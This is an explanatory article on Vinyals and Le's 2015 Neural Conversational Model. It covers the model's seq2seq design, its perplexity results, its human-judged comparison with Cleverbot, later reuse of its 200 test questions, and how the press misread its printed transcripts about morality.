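# Vinyals and Le's "A Neural Conversational Model" (2015) and its comparison with Cleverbot

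## What was the model, and how did it produce a reply?

In June 2015, Google researchers Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published *A Neural Conversational Model*, a short paper about a chatbot that learned to talk from transcripts alone, with no hand-written rules of conversation. A neural network took in a line of dialogue and predicted the next line, which served as the reply. Vinyals and Le presented the work that year at the Deep Learning Workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper became known for its printed conversations about morality and the purpose of life, and for a test in which human judges preferred the chatbot's answers more often than Cleverbot's. Cleverbot, Rollo Carpenter's public chatbot, answers with lines that people have typed to it in earlier conversations.

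Vinyals and Le's chatbot is called the Neural Conversational Model, or NCM. They trained one version on film subtitles and another on chat logs from an IT helpdesk. The subtitle version is better known, and "NCM" usually refers to it.

Most chatbots of the time ran on hand-written rules. Csáky (2019), in *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models*, gives a typical example, in which the user types "I like" followed by anything and the chatbot answers "I too like" and repeats the rest. Systems for practical jobs, such as booking a flight, chained several hand-built stages and worked only for that job. Vinyals and Le wanted to replace these rules and stages with a single network that learned all its parameters from example conversations.

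Vinyals and Le cite two groups that had applied neural networks to conversation slightly earlier. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, trained recurrent networks on Twitter exchanges, but used them to score candidate replies that other programs had produced. They named direct generation as a promising next step. In March, Shang, Lu and Li (2015) described a network that wrote its own replies in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*. They trained it on 4.4 million pairs of posts and responses from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, and it handled one post and one response at a time. The NCM was therefore not the first neural network to write a reply, but Vinyals and Le used a much larger body of dialogue and, in the helpdesk version, conversations that ran for many turns.

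### From "ABC" to "WXYZ"

The model's design came from machine translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le had trained a network to read an English sentence and write a French one. A design that reads one string of words and then writes another is called sequence-to-sequence, or seq2seq. Vinyals and Le kept this design but trained the network on lines of dialogue paired with the lines that followed, instead of sentences paired with their translations.

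In Vinyals and Le's example, one person says "ABC" and the other replies "WXYZ". Each letter stands for a token, which here means a word or a punctuation mark. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent neural network that reads tokens in order and carries a memory from each to the next. This memory, called the hidden state, is a long list of numbers. The network combines a vector for A with the initial hidden state, then repeats the step with the updated state for B, C and a marker that ends the message. By the time it reaches the marker, its hidden state depends on the whole message. Vinyals and Le call this state the "thought vector" because it stores the information in the sentence, or thought, "ABC". The thought vector contains as many numbers for "hello" as for a forty-word complaint, and whatever the reply takes from the message has to pass through it.

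The network then generates the reply one token at a time, without first choosing a whole sentence. From the thought vector, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program outputs the most likely one, say W. The program then feeds W back in as the next input, which updates the hidden state and produces new probabilities for the token after W. X, Y and Z follow in the same way, and the reply ends when the most likely next token is the end marker.

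Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token is "i" with probability 0.5 or "no" with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "i", but if the best continuation has a probability of only 0.3, the whole reply has a probability of at most 0.15. If the reply can end straight after "no" with probability 0.9, the reply "no" has a probability of 0.36. Beam search avoids some of these mistakes by tracking several partial replies at once. At each step, it extends each of them with every word in the vocabulary and keeps only the most probable few. At the end, it picks the complete reply with the highest overall probability.

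In translation, beam search did modestly better than greedy choice. Sutskever and colleagues measured the overlap of their output with human translations, and their best system's score rose from 33.0 with greedy choice to 34.5 with a beam of two candidates and 34.8 with twelve. Vinyals and Le describe greedy choice as their own procedure and beam search as a possible alternative, but they do not state which produced the printed conversations. Csáky points out that greedy choice always gives the same reply to the same input.

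In principle, the input is everything the two parties have typed so far, joined into a single string, and the network has no other record of the conversation. For the subtitle version, however, Vinyals and Le trained the network to predict each sentence from only the sentence before it.

### The training loss, and what a perplexity of 17 means

During training the right answer is available, because the transcript contains it. After "ABC" the program feeds in W, X, Y and Z whatever the network would have chosen, and at each step it notes the probability that the network gave to the true next token. The loss for one pair of lines is the sum

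L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the message and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the recorded reply, including the end marker. A true token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum, and an improbable one adds a lot. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how to nudge each parameter so that the loss falls. (Vinyals and Le write that training *maximises* the cross entropy, which must be a slip. Cross entropy is this loss averaged over tokens, and training lowers it. Sordoni and colleagues write the same kind of sum as a quantity to minimise.)

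Perplexity is the same loss in more readable units. Researchers run the trained network on text that it did not see in training, add up the loss, divide by the number of tokens N, and undo the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

Smith (2017), in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, explains perplexity as a branching factor, the effective number of choices the model has at each word. The subtitle version reached a perplexity of 17, so on average it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. A network that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to every word in a 100,000-word vocabulary would score 100,000, and one that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1 would score 1.

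### Two sets of conversations

| | Helpdesk version | Subtitle version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 30M tokens | 62M sentences (923M tokens) |
| Held-out text | 3M tokens | 26M sentences (395M tokens) |
| LSTM | one layer of 1,024 cells | two layers of 4,096 cells each |
| Vocabulary | 20,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Perplexity | 8 | 17 |
| Perplexity of the n-gram model | 18 | 28 (smoothed 5-gram) |

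The last row gives the baseline, an n-gram model. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines this as a model that predicts the next word from only the last few words, by counting what followed them in the training text. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words. Many valid sequences never appear in the training text, and a single one with probability zero would make the perplexity infinite, so builders "smooth" the model by moving a little probability to these unseen sequences.

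The drop in perplexity from 28 to 17 means that, on average, the network gave each true token about 1.6 times the probability that the 5-gram model gave it. Over a six-token reply, that compounds to a factor of about 20. Vinyals and Le took the gap as a sign that the network had captured "important long-range correlations". That is plausible, because by the fifth word of a reply a 5-gram model no longer has access to the message, but it is probably not the whole explanation. A neural network also represents similar words by similar vectors, so it can learn about a rare phrase from similar, more common phrases, which plain counting cannot do. The gap reflects both advantages, and a fairer test of how much the message helped would have been to compare the LSTM with the same LSTM without the message.

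The helpdesk model's lower perplexity, 8 against 17, doesn't show that it was the better conversationalist. Smith warns against comparing the perplexities of models with different vocabularies, and these two vocabularies differ in size by a factor of five. Models usually treat every word outside the vocabulary as the same "unknown" token, so a smaller vocabulary makes prediction easier. The helpdesk text was also more predictable, because staff ask the same questions all day and Vinyals and Le had removed common names, numbers and full web addresses, which are among the hardest things to predict. The n-gram model also had a lower perplexity on the helpdesk text, at 18 against 28.

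Vinyals and Le also tried adding attention to the subtitle version. Attention lets the network use its hidden states for all the words of the message while it generates the reply, so that the reply no longer depends on the thought vector alone. It did not significantly improve perplexity. Evidence from Shang and colleagues, however, suggests that a single vector is not enough for short lines of dialogue. Five people scored their system's replies from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.97 for the variant with a single vector, 1.07 for one with attention, and 1.16 for a combination of the two. The results do not strictly conflict, because the language and the data were different. Shang and colleagues had also rejected perplexity as a test of replies because, in their view, it does not properly measure whether a response sounds natural or is relevant to the post.

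A more basic problem was that the subtitles do not record who is speaking. Vinyals and Le assumed that each sentence came from a different character than the one before, and used every sentence both as a message and as a reply. If a character told a friend to wait in the car and added that he would be ten minutes, the network would learn the second sentence as a reply to the first. Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, warn that a model may learn to continue the same speaker's turn instead of replying to it. They add that films are full of names for people who are visible to the viewer but not available to the network. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, made the same assumption about speakers and noted that two neighbouring lines may belong to different scenes. According to *A Repository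 of Conversational Datasets* (2019), they may even come from different shows.

It is hard to say how much this noise hurt the NCM. Lison and Bibauw tried giving less weight to dubious training pairs in a chatbot that selects replies rather than writing them. The share of cases in which it ranked the true reply first among ten candidates rose from 44% to 47% on film scripts and from 52% to 56% on stage plays. Their human evaluation was inconclusive. If those gains carry over to the NCM, the noise was a handicap but hardly its main problem.

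### The helpdesk sessions

The helpdesk logs did not have this problem. A typical chat was 400 words long, and special tokens marked whose turn it was. Vinyals and Le print three sessions with the version trained on these logs, covering remote access, a crashing browser and a forgotten password. The remote access session is their best example of a useful multi-turn exchange.

In one sample conversation, a user cannot get into the VPN, the private connection through which staff reach a company's network from outside. The chatbot asks which operating system the user has, what the error message is, which version of the connection software they have, whether it asks for a certificate, and whether they are at home or at work. It then gives the address of a web page, tells the user to enter a name and password there, and suggests logging in again. The user reports that it works. Vinyals and Le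 add that the page contained information about VPN access.

The chatbot stays on one problem throughout and asks its questions in a sensible order, but it is less clear whether it uses the answers. In the VPN session, the user says "linux" and later does not know the software version, and the chatbot continues with much the same questions it would have asked anyone with a VPN complaint. It asks for the error message twice. In the browser session, the user says the machine runs Linux, yet the chatbot asks whether it is a Windows machine and then which version of Windows. Once the user has repeated the answer, the chatbot produces commands that do belong to Linux, so the answer may have partly affected its reply. It also offers to take remote control of the computer, as a technician in the logs would have done, although it could only produce text.

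These sessions were simulations in which a person played the customer, so there may have been no real fault behind "yes, now it works." Vinyals and Le call the sessions samples and don't say how many they ran or how they chose these three. The VPN session is good evidence that the method can produce a coherent support chat, but it doesn't show how often the method does so.

### The wrong objective

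Vinyals and Le write in the abstract that the model converses well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function", and in the body of the paper they say that a seq2seq model could not "solve" dialogue. People talk to exchange information, usually with an aim that takes more than one turn to reach, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts the next line. The model also has no component that keeps its answers consistent or supplies general knowledge of the world.

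The loss compares the model's output with the one reply in the transcript. This is less of a problem in translation, where the method came from, because a translation has to keep the meaning of the original, while replies can vary much more. Shang and colleagues give the example of someone who posts that they are eating a fish sandwich. One friend objects that it is eleven in the morning, another says it sounds yummy, and a third asks which restaurant. All three are good replies, but if the transcript contains only one of them, the loss counts the others as errors. The loss also favours safe answers such as "i don't know", which later researchers tried to fix. In the helpdesk version, it gives each token of a technician's "have a nice night" the same weight as each token of the address of the page that solves the problem, and it doesn't measure whether the customer got back onto the network.

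## What did the comparison with Cleverbot measure?

The training loss doesn't measure whether people would like a reply, so Vinyals and Le also had human judges compare the answers that the subtitle version of the NCM and Cleverbot gave to the same 200 questions. The judges preferred the NCM's answer on 97 questions and Cleverbot's on 60. Because of how Cleverbot works, the test suited one chatbot better than the other, which affects how the score should be interpreted.

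### How Cleverbot finds a reply

Vinyals and Le call Cleverbot a "rule-based bot", which is misleading. According to *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), an article by Existor, the company behind Cleverbot, the program doesn't use simple programmed tricks or simple keyword searches. In 1982, Carpenter had the idea of reusing people's lines as replies, and the chatbot went online in 1996 as Jabberwacky.

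Existor explains the method by starting from an empty database. A user types "hello", and the program stores this as a way to open a conversation. It has no other reply stored, so it answers "hello". The user then types "how are you?", and the program stores that as something a person said after "hello". The next time someone says "hello", the program has a second possible reply.

Existor estimated that Cleverbot had 7 or 8 billion interactions between 1996 and late 2015, each consisting of a line from the bot and the user's response. The company had kept about 1.4 billion of them, and the program searched 279 million for a reply. It compares the whole current conversation with the stored ones, finds the closest overlap, and returns a line that a person once typed. The comparison uses whole lines rather than separate words, but Existor does not describe the algorithm. The system's rules decide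 which lines enter the active database. They favour longer, less repetitive lines and remove most of the swearing.

The test therefore compared a program that writes new replies with one that retrieves old human replies. It also compared two bodies of text, film subtitles and Cleverbot's logs, so we can't tell from the result how much of the difference came from the method. Existor looked for a consistent relation between questions and answers in both kinds of text, and its measure gave 21% for Cleverbot's logs and at most 3% for film subtitles. By that measure, the NCM had the worse material to learn from. However, Existor had devised the measure itself and was offering its data to other companies. It had also begun to train a small recurrent network on 7.5 million rows of the logs, which kept the data but changed the method. It published only sample replies from that network and did not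 compare them with Cleverbot's.

Cleverbot's method depends on context, and each new line of a conversation gives it more to match. Existor put the median length of a stored conversation at 23 interactions, whereas a question on its own is one line. The subtitle version of the NCM had trained on single lines, and Vinyals and Le note in the June version of the paper that its context was "limited to the question". Single questions were thus the NCM's normal input, but they gave Cleverbot much less context than it usually had.

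Cleverbot may have had a different problem. If the researchers typed all the questions into one running conversation, the program would have tried to match a long string of unrelated quiz questions, which few earlier users would have typed. Two of its printed answers suggest this might have happened. It asked for the name of the user's husband when asked whether a cat has a wing, and again when asked whether a cat can fly. This evidence is weak because Cleverbot can also change the subject for no clear reason.

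### The score

Vinyals and Le recruited the judges through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Four judges compared the two bots' answers to each question. Each picked the bot they preferred or declared a tie if the answers were equally good, and a verdict counted if three of the four agreed.

| Verdict | Questions | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NCM preferred | 97 | 48.5% |
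| Cleverbot preferred | 60 | 30% |
| Tie | 20 | 10% |
| Judges disagreed | 23 | 11.5% |

The paper gives only the counts, and the percentages and other statistics here are calculated from them. The NCM won slightly less than half of all the questions, but 61.8% of the 157 that had a winner (95% confidence interval about 54% to 69%). If a fair coin had decided each of those 157 questions, a split at least as uneven as 97 to 60 would occur about four times in a thousand (two-sided sign test, p = 0.004), so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

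The judges also agreed more often than they would have by guessing. At least three of the four agreed on 177 of the 200 questions. If all four had picked at random among the NCM, Cleverbot and a tie, that would have happened on about 67 questions, or on 125 if they never chose a tie.

But the interval and the sign test treat the questions as independent random draws from a larger pool, and Vinyals and Le chose the questions themselves. Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, reused the set and describe it as hand-crafted, with several near-duplicates. For example, two questions ask whether the chatbot is a leader or a follower, with the options in opposite order. The duplicates probably matter little, since Sedoc and Ungar removed only six of the 200 questions as redundant.

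A more serious problem is that the set contains questions that Vinyals and Le had already tried. Sedoc and Ungar mention "my name is david . what is my name ?" and a question about the purpose of being intelligent. Both appeared in the June version of the paper with answers from the NCM and Cleverbot, so Vinyals and Le knew how both bots had answered at least some of the questions before the judges saw them. They may still have chosen fairly, but a confidence interval can't correct for the choice of questions. The p-value supports the claim that the judges preferred the NCM on these questions, but it is much weaker evidence about questions that someone else would have asked.

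### What a preference could mean

Vinyals and Le print four of the judged pairs. When asked for the deepest spot in the world, the NCM said "The pacific ocean" and Cleverbot said "What?" When asked whether it liked Mexican or Indian food, the NCM said "I hate it" and Cleverbot said "I love Mexican food." In both of these pairs, only one reply properly answers the question, and the judges agreed on a winner.

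The other two pairs are harder to judge. For "Who are you crazy about?", the judges declared a tie between the NCM's "You're the one who's crazy" and Cleverbot's "Who are you?" When asked for thirty plus forty, the NCM said "Sixty?" and Cleverbot asked what they should talk about. The judges understandably disagreed on this pair, since the NCM's answer was relevant but wrong and Cleverbot ignored the question. The paper mentions no instruction on whether to value correctness, relevance or charm, so the judges may have used different criteria.

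A vote for the NCM also doesn't mean that its answer was good. Cleverbot often set a low bar, as some of the factual questions in the paper show:

| Question | NCM | Cleverbot |
|---|---|---|
| What is the color of a yellow car? | yellow | Brown |
| How many legs does a cat have? | four, i think | An ant |
| Is sky blue or black? | blue | I am 200 years old |
| How many legs does a centipede have? | eight | from thirty to two hundred |
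| Who is Skywalker? | he is a hero | Anakin and Luke, both from Star Wars |

Cleverbot's answers in the last two rows are shortened. The centipede answer reads like a sentence from an encyclopaedia, which a user had presumably typed in. One would expect this from retrieval, since the reply can be better informed than anything the NCM produced if the database contains a suitable line, and irrelevant if the program matches the wrong one.

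Vinyals and Le print both bots' answers to eight general knowledge questions. Cleverbot got two right, and the NCM got seven right if "he is a hero" counts as correct. This isn't a fair score either, because Vinyals and Le chose which of Cleverbot's answers to print. The NCM also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two, but the paper gives no Cleverbot answers to those questions.

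Judging one reply at a time also hides contradictions. The NCM said it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and a doctor when asked what it did. Cleverbot said it worked in mental health, and then that it had no job. Each of these answers is acceptable on its own, so neither bot would lose a vote for contradicting itself.

### Missing details and a late addition

Vinyals and Le do not report whether they varied the order of the two answers or whether the judges knew which bot had written which. If the NCM's answer always came first, some of its lead could have come from judges favoring the first option. The paper also doesn't say whether the same four people judged all 200 questions. Nor does it say how Cleverbot was queried or whether its first answer was always used, though a footnote mentions that Cleverbot can answer the same question differently on another trial. None of this shows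 that the test was biased, but any of these unreported details could have affected the result of 97 to 60.

The test was also a late addition. The version of the paper dated 23 June 2015 includes the sample answers from Cleverbot but no human evaluation. In that version, Vinyals and Le write that they had judged quality by "manual inspection and by computing the perplexity", and that both methods had obvious drawbacks. The human evaluation appears in the next version, dated 22 July. In the June abstract, they wrote that the model could extract knowledge from its training text, and in July they added that it "is able to converse well".

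The press covered the chatbot in late June, before the test against Cleverbot, so the first reports relied on the printed conversations. Running a test after publication was a reasonable response to a weakness Vinyals and Le had acknowledged in the June version, but it meant that they chose the questions after the bots' most striking answers were public.

### Other researchers reuse the questions

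Vinyals and Le posted the 200 questions and the bots' answers online, which made the set unusually easy to reuse. They did not release the model, so researchers who wanted to compare a new chatbot with it had to build their own copies, which varied widely in quality.

In *ChatEval* (2019), Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues tried to standardise such comparisons. On the ChatEval website, researchers upload their chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions, and three Mechanical Turk workers compare each answer with another system's. A test on all 200 questions costs $7.20. The team found that no model they had trained or that was available online matched the original NCM in human ratings.

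Size may be part of the reason, since the models Sedoc and colleagues trained had two layers of 512 units and the NCM had two layers of 4,096. In any case, a later system that beats "a seq2seq baseline" has not necessarily beaten the NCM.

Sedoc and Ungar then compared the NCM's original answers with those of newer systems and with two sets of answers written by people. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the usefulness of the exam questions together. Here the "student" is a pair of chatbots. With three judges, one bot's score on a question is its votes minus its rival's, from −3 to 3. The model gives the probability that the score reaches some level c as

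P(score ≥ c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − b)))

where θ is the quality gap between the two bots, b is how hard it is to reach c on that question, and α is how sharply the question separates good systems from bad ones. The estimates of θ, with the sign set so that positive numbers favour the NCM, were as follows:

| NCM compared with | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
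| Seq2seq model trained on Twitter | 1.43 | 0.27 | yes |
| OpenNMT seq2seq model trained on subtitles | 1.03 | 0.29 | yes |
| CakeChat | 0.72 | 0.26 | yes |
| Blender | 0.35 | 0.26 | no |
| DialoGPT | 0.22 | 0.25 | no |
| First set of human answers | 0.22 | 0.26 | no |
| Second set of human answers | −0.38 | 0.32 | no |

CakeChat is a chatbot from Replika.ai, trained on Twitter. Blender and DialoGPT were leading chatbots of 2020 and used the transformer, a newer network design that relies on attention. The NCM, a model from 2015, was surprisingly competitive with them, but Sedoc and Ungar give two reasons for caution. The NCM may be "overfit" to these questions, meaning it does better on them than it would on others, and Blender's makers designed it for conversations of several turns.

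The NCM could have overfitted without memorising the answers. Vinyals and Le say that most of the questions in their printed conversations do not appear in the training text. But if they favoured questions that the NCM had answered well, the effect on the ratings would be similar. Sedoc and Ungar say that they had too few ratings to tell whether the NCM was worse than people, so the comparison with human answers does not show that it was as good.

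They did not rate Cleverbot's answers, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 97 to 60 score. The results do support the view that the NCM was strong for its time on these questions.

### Could a chatbot beat people on these questions?

*An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) used the 200 questions and four other sets to compare ten chatbots, which did not include the original NCM or Cleverbot. On the 200 questions, Blender won more pairings than either set of human answers. In direct comparisons, it received 40% of the votes to the first set's 30%, with the rest ties, and 36% to the second set's 34%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

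The ranking by pairings won is fragile. In the published votes, Blender won eight of nine pairings. Each human set won seven of eight, with one fewer pairing because the researchers did not pair the human sets with each other. Most of Blender's wins were narrow, and a count of wins ignores margins. The first human set beat ConvAI2, a seq2seq chatbot, by 70% to 23%, while Blender lost to it by 35% to 37%. When Lee and colleagues used two statistical methods that estimate each system's strength from all the results together, Blender fell to fourth place with one and fifth with the other.

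Blender's loss to ConvAI2 was suspect. Lee and colleagues read through the votes and found 54 in which a judge had chosen a clearly worse answer. All 54 came from seven judges, who seem to have been guessing. Agreement between judges was generally low, with the experiments scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement does not rule out a significant difference between two systems, but it makes a two-point lead weak evidence of one.

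Length may have affected the votes too. Blender's answers averaged 16.3 words, while the two human sets averaged 2.9 and 5.4. Three-word answers written for a research task probably don't show how well people converse. But length can't fully explain the votes, since a smaller version of Blender wrote even longer answers than the large one and received fewer votes.

Vinyals and Le's 200 questions were better than some other sets at telling good systems from bad ones. Lee and colleagues measured this by checking how closely the votes on each question followed the overall result. Many lines drawn at random from Twitter and film scripts did poorly, and a set taken from people's chats with bots also had more weak questions than the 200. Sedoc and Ungar give the example of "Not really", a line from Twitter that is hard to answer without knowing what came before. Most of Vinyals and Le's questions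 make sense on their own, so they give a clearer comparison of single replies.

For the same reason, they are a poor guide to longer conversations. Lee and colleagues also tested replies to three-turn extracts from dialogues for learners of English. On these extracts, the human replies beat Blender's by 38% to 21%, and Blender beat DialoGPT by 79% to 10%, compared with only 40% to 36% on the 200 questions. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.6 between ratings of single replies and ratings of whole conversations. Results on the 200 questions are therefore some evidence of how well a chatbot converses, but they don't measure its use of earlier turns, on which Cleverbot's method depends.

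## What do the conversations about morality and the meaning of life show?

The 200 questions tested single replies, but the transcripts that Vinyals and Le published in June look like whole conversations, and they brought the NCM most of its fame. In one, a person asks the NCM what the purpose of life is, and it answers "to serve the greater good". It says the purpose of living is "to live forever", the purpose of dying is "to have a life", and the purpose of existence is "to find out what happens when we get to the planet earth". When asked about the purpose of emotions, it answers "i don't know".

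Another transcript consists of 19 exchanges about morality. The person asks what is immoral, and the NCM answers "the fact that you have a child". The person keeps asking for a definition of morality, claims to be upset, and pleads for help, but gets replies such as "i don't have ethics" and "you're not a cop". Near the end the person types "be moral!" and the NCM answers "be a man!" When the person claims to have liked the discussion, it replies "and how i'm not in the mood for a philosophical debate". The person finally asks what it likes to talk about, and it answers "nothing".

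Read from top to bottom, the exchange seems like a quarrel between a patient human and a machine losing its temper, and several reporters interpreted it that way.

### The press reports

Mizroch (2015) wrote in The Wall Street Journal on 26 June that the program "becomes exasperated" and ends the conversation by "lashing out", under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Machine Gets Testy With Its Programmer*. The Next Web published *Google AI research features a chilling chatbot who hates children* (2015) the same day, basing the headline on the reply about having a child. In The Independent, Griffin (2015) wrote in *Google AI robot answers the meaning of life* that Google had created a "super-intelligent robot". Speed (2015), in the New Statesman's *I don't have ethics*, reported that things "got most heated" when the talk turned to philosophy. The headline of McAlone's Business Insider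 report, *Google's artificial intelligence bot thinks the purpose of life is 'to live forever'*, presents the NCM's answer about the purpose of living as its answer about the purpose of life.

All of these reports except Mizroch's passed on some of the paper's cautions. The Next Web quoted the statements that the model gives "unsatisfying answers" and has no consistent personality, and McAlone quoted the first. Griffin mentioned that the NCM gave contradictory answers about its job. Speed reported that it lacked a coherent personality, then joked that she could sense one anyway, "a grumpy anti-philosopher with a hatred of children".

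The reporters' cuts probably misled readers more than their adjectives did. Mizroch printed 11 of the 19 exchanges. He started at "i don't have ethics" and dropped "you're not a cop", so his version stays on topic much better than the original. In Speed's version, the reply about having a child is followed directly by "i'm not ashamed of being a philosopher!", as if the NCM had said both in one outburst. In the original, four questions and three other replies separate them. Griffin joined the person's remark about liking the discussion to the NCM's reply that it was not in the mood, and attributed both to the robot.

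Some readers objected at once. Gizmodo's *No, an AI Did Not Just "Lash Out" at Its Human Programmer* printed the whole exchange to show how absurd it was, and denied that any reasoning or introspection had taken place. On the technology forum Slashdot, mbeckman's *WSJ Overstates the Case Of the Testy A.I* called the Journal's account nonsense. A commenter there who claimed to work in the field explained more usefully that the model learns good replies to inputs without understanding what is going on. These objections are about what such a network can understand in general, but the June paper contains a simpler reason to doubt that there was a quarrel.

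### One line at a time

Just before the transcripts, Vinyals and Le note that the context available to the model is "limited to the question". The NCM therefore computed each reply from only the line the person had just typed, with no record of earlier questions or its own answers. This limit fits its training on single subtitle sentences. The person could read the whole conversation on the screen and chose each new line accordingly, so all of the continuity came from the person.

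The July version reprints the transcripts without that sentence. Someone who reads only that version can easily assume that the NCM was given the whole exchange, especially since the general description of the model allows for it.

None of the five press reports mentions the limit, though all appeared after the June version that states it. Some coverage got it backwards. Clark (2015), in *The search giant has a fresh development in artificial intelligence*, credited Google's system with "context-sensitive discussions" on subjects including philosophy. CNET's *The meaning of life, according to Google's chatbot AI* (2015) complained that Cleverbot "can only focus on one exchange at a time" and presented Google's work as an improvement. In these transcripts, however, the NCM worked on one line at a time, while Cleverbot's method uses the whole conversation.

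The replies seem much less dramatic when each is matched with the single line that produced it. The two replies about God look the most connected. Asked "what is the definition of altruism?", the NCM answers "if you don't believe in god, then you don't know". Asked next for the definition of morality, it answers "well, the truth is, you're not a believer in god almighty". The second reply seems to continue an accusation from the first, but the NCM had no access to the first reply when it produced the second. The two questions share most of their wording and ask about related ideas, so they probably left the network in similar hidden states, from which similar replies are likely. Film characters who argue about right and wrong may well bring up God, too, though the paper doesn't trace any reply to its source.

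The same explanation applies to "i don't have ethics" and "i don't know what ethics is", which are also consecutive replies. Neither input contains the word "ethics", but both contain "morality", which tends to occur with it.

A little later, the conversation loses coherence. When the person asks "seriously, what is morality?", the NCM replies "what is the definition of living?" The person then asks what living has to do with morality. Someone who had just raised the subject would have something to say about it, but the NCM replies "you're not a cop", which has no visible connection with either of the previous two lines.

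The reply "be a man!" is easier to explain, since it copies the form of the command just before it, "be moral!" A network that has learned to answer one short command with another could produce this supposed outburst without anger.

The reply about not being in the mood may come from a fault in the training data. The person's line ends in three dots and the reply begins with "and how", so the two lines read as one sentence by one speaker. Lison and Bibauw warned that a model trained on subtitles may learn to continue the same speaker's turn. If that happened here, Griffin's mistake is understandable.

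If the program always picked the most likely reply, the person could have typed the 19 lines in any order and received the same 19 replies. We can't check this directly from the transcripts, because no question occurs twice in exactly the same words. The closest is "what is morality?", which the person asks once plainly and once with "seriously" in front. The program answers the first with "what is altruism?" and the second with the question about living. The only difference available to the network was one extra word and a comma, though a reader may take the second reply as a sign of growing impatience.

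The NCM's apparent refusal to cooperate also has a dull explanation. Four of its 19 replies contain "i don't know" in some form:

- "i don't know what ethics is"
- "i don't know how to tell you"
- "i don't know"
- "i'm sorry, i don't know what else to say"

These are generic replies, which the training loss favours because they fit almost any question, though they would sound like stonewalling from a person who had just been asked the same thing several times. The NCM also could not have ended the conversation, although Mizroch said it did. It produced a reply to every line, and the exchange stopped when the person stopped typing.

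### Memory and common sense

Vinyals and Le find the samples encouraging. They write that the model can "remember facts, understand contexts, perform common sense reasoning" and can generalise to new questions. Their transcripts support some of this, but in a weaker sense than the words suggest.

The best evidence for memory is the line "my name is david . what is my name ?", to which the NCM answers "david". When the name is John, it answers "john". It must have carried the name through the thought vector into the reply, a real ability that a fixed answer could not imitate. But the name and the question came in the same input. If the person had given the name in one input and asked for it in the next, the NCM could not have recalled it. Given the same two inputs, Cleverbot asks David how old he is and answers "John" to John, so it gets one of the two right.

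The NCM said it was a leader when asked "are you a leader or a follower?", and again when the options were reversed, so it wasn't just repeating whichever option came first or last. This doesn't show that it weighed the options, because "leader" may simply be more likely than "follower" after "i'm a" in reply to a question like this. Its answers about famous people are better evidence that it had learned facts from the subtitles. It called Cleopatra "very regal" and the footballer Messi "a great player". It also used "she" and "he" correctly, and "it" for England under Elizabeth, without having been given a list of names and genders.

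For common sense, the paper prints 16 general knowledge questions. The NCM got ten right, if "he is a hero" counts for Skywalker, but the kind of question made a large difference:

| Kind of question | Examples | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The question contains the answer | Is sky blue or black? What is the color of a yellow car? | 2 of 2 |
| Yes or no | Does a cat have a tail? Can a cat fly? | 3 of 3 |
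| The NCM must supply the answer | How many legs does a spider have? What is the color of blood? | 5 of 11 |

The groups and counts are calculated from the transcript. They are small, and Vinyals and Le chose which questions to print, so the shares are weak evidence of how the NCM would do elsewhere. The errors are more informative. Asked how many legs a cat has, the NCM answered "four, i think", and for a spider it used the same phrase with a different number, "three, i think". It gave a centipede eight legs, which would have been right for the spider. The model had evidently learned that a question beginning "how many legs" calls for a number, and it may have learned the right number for cats, but nothing suggests that it reasoned about the animals.

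The clearest case is arithmetic, where the NCM answered that two plus two is four and that ten minus two is seventy-two. A commenter on Hacker News, another technology forum, pointed out that "two plus two equals four" is a common sentence, while "ten minus two equals eight" is not. On that account, the NCM recalled a familiar phrase for the first question and had none to recall for the second. The design could learn some arithmetic from suitable examples, but film dialogue contains hardly any. When another commenter argued that such a network could never learn to add in general, because it can't store intermediate results, a third replied that researchers had already trained LSTMs to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, though the testing method inflated that figure.

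### New questions, but new answers?

Vinyals and Le consider the NCM's ability to answer questions outside its training set perhaps its most significant feature in practice. Apart from the opening small talk, most of the questions they print from the subtitle version do not appear in that set. This counts against the idea that the program looked up each question in a table. However, it applies only to exact wording, and close variants of a new question may be common in the training set.

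The paper makes no such statement about the answers. The phrase "to serve the greater good" could easily be a line from a film, and the network could reproduce it word for word if training had made each word the most likely next word. One reader in the Hacker News thread joked that the reply about reaching planet Earth came from *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a fleet searching for Earth, but nobody in the thread checked.

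Press reports disagreed about whether the model's answers were new, and neither side gave evidence. McAlone wrote that the bot could form new answers to new questions. Gizmodo, trying to correct the record, wrote that the chatbot was "strictly pulling lines from movie scripts", which is closer to how Cleverbot works. The NCM generated every reply one token at a time, but the finished reply could still match one of the 62 million sentences in its training data. Searching the subtitles for each printed answer would have shown whether it did.

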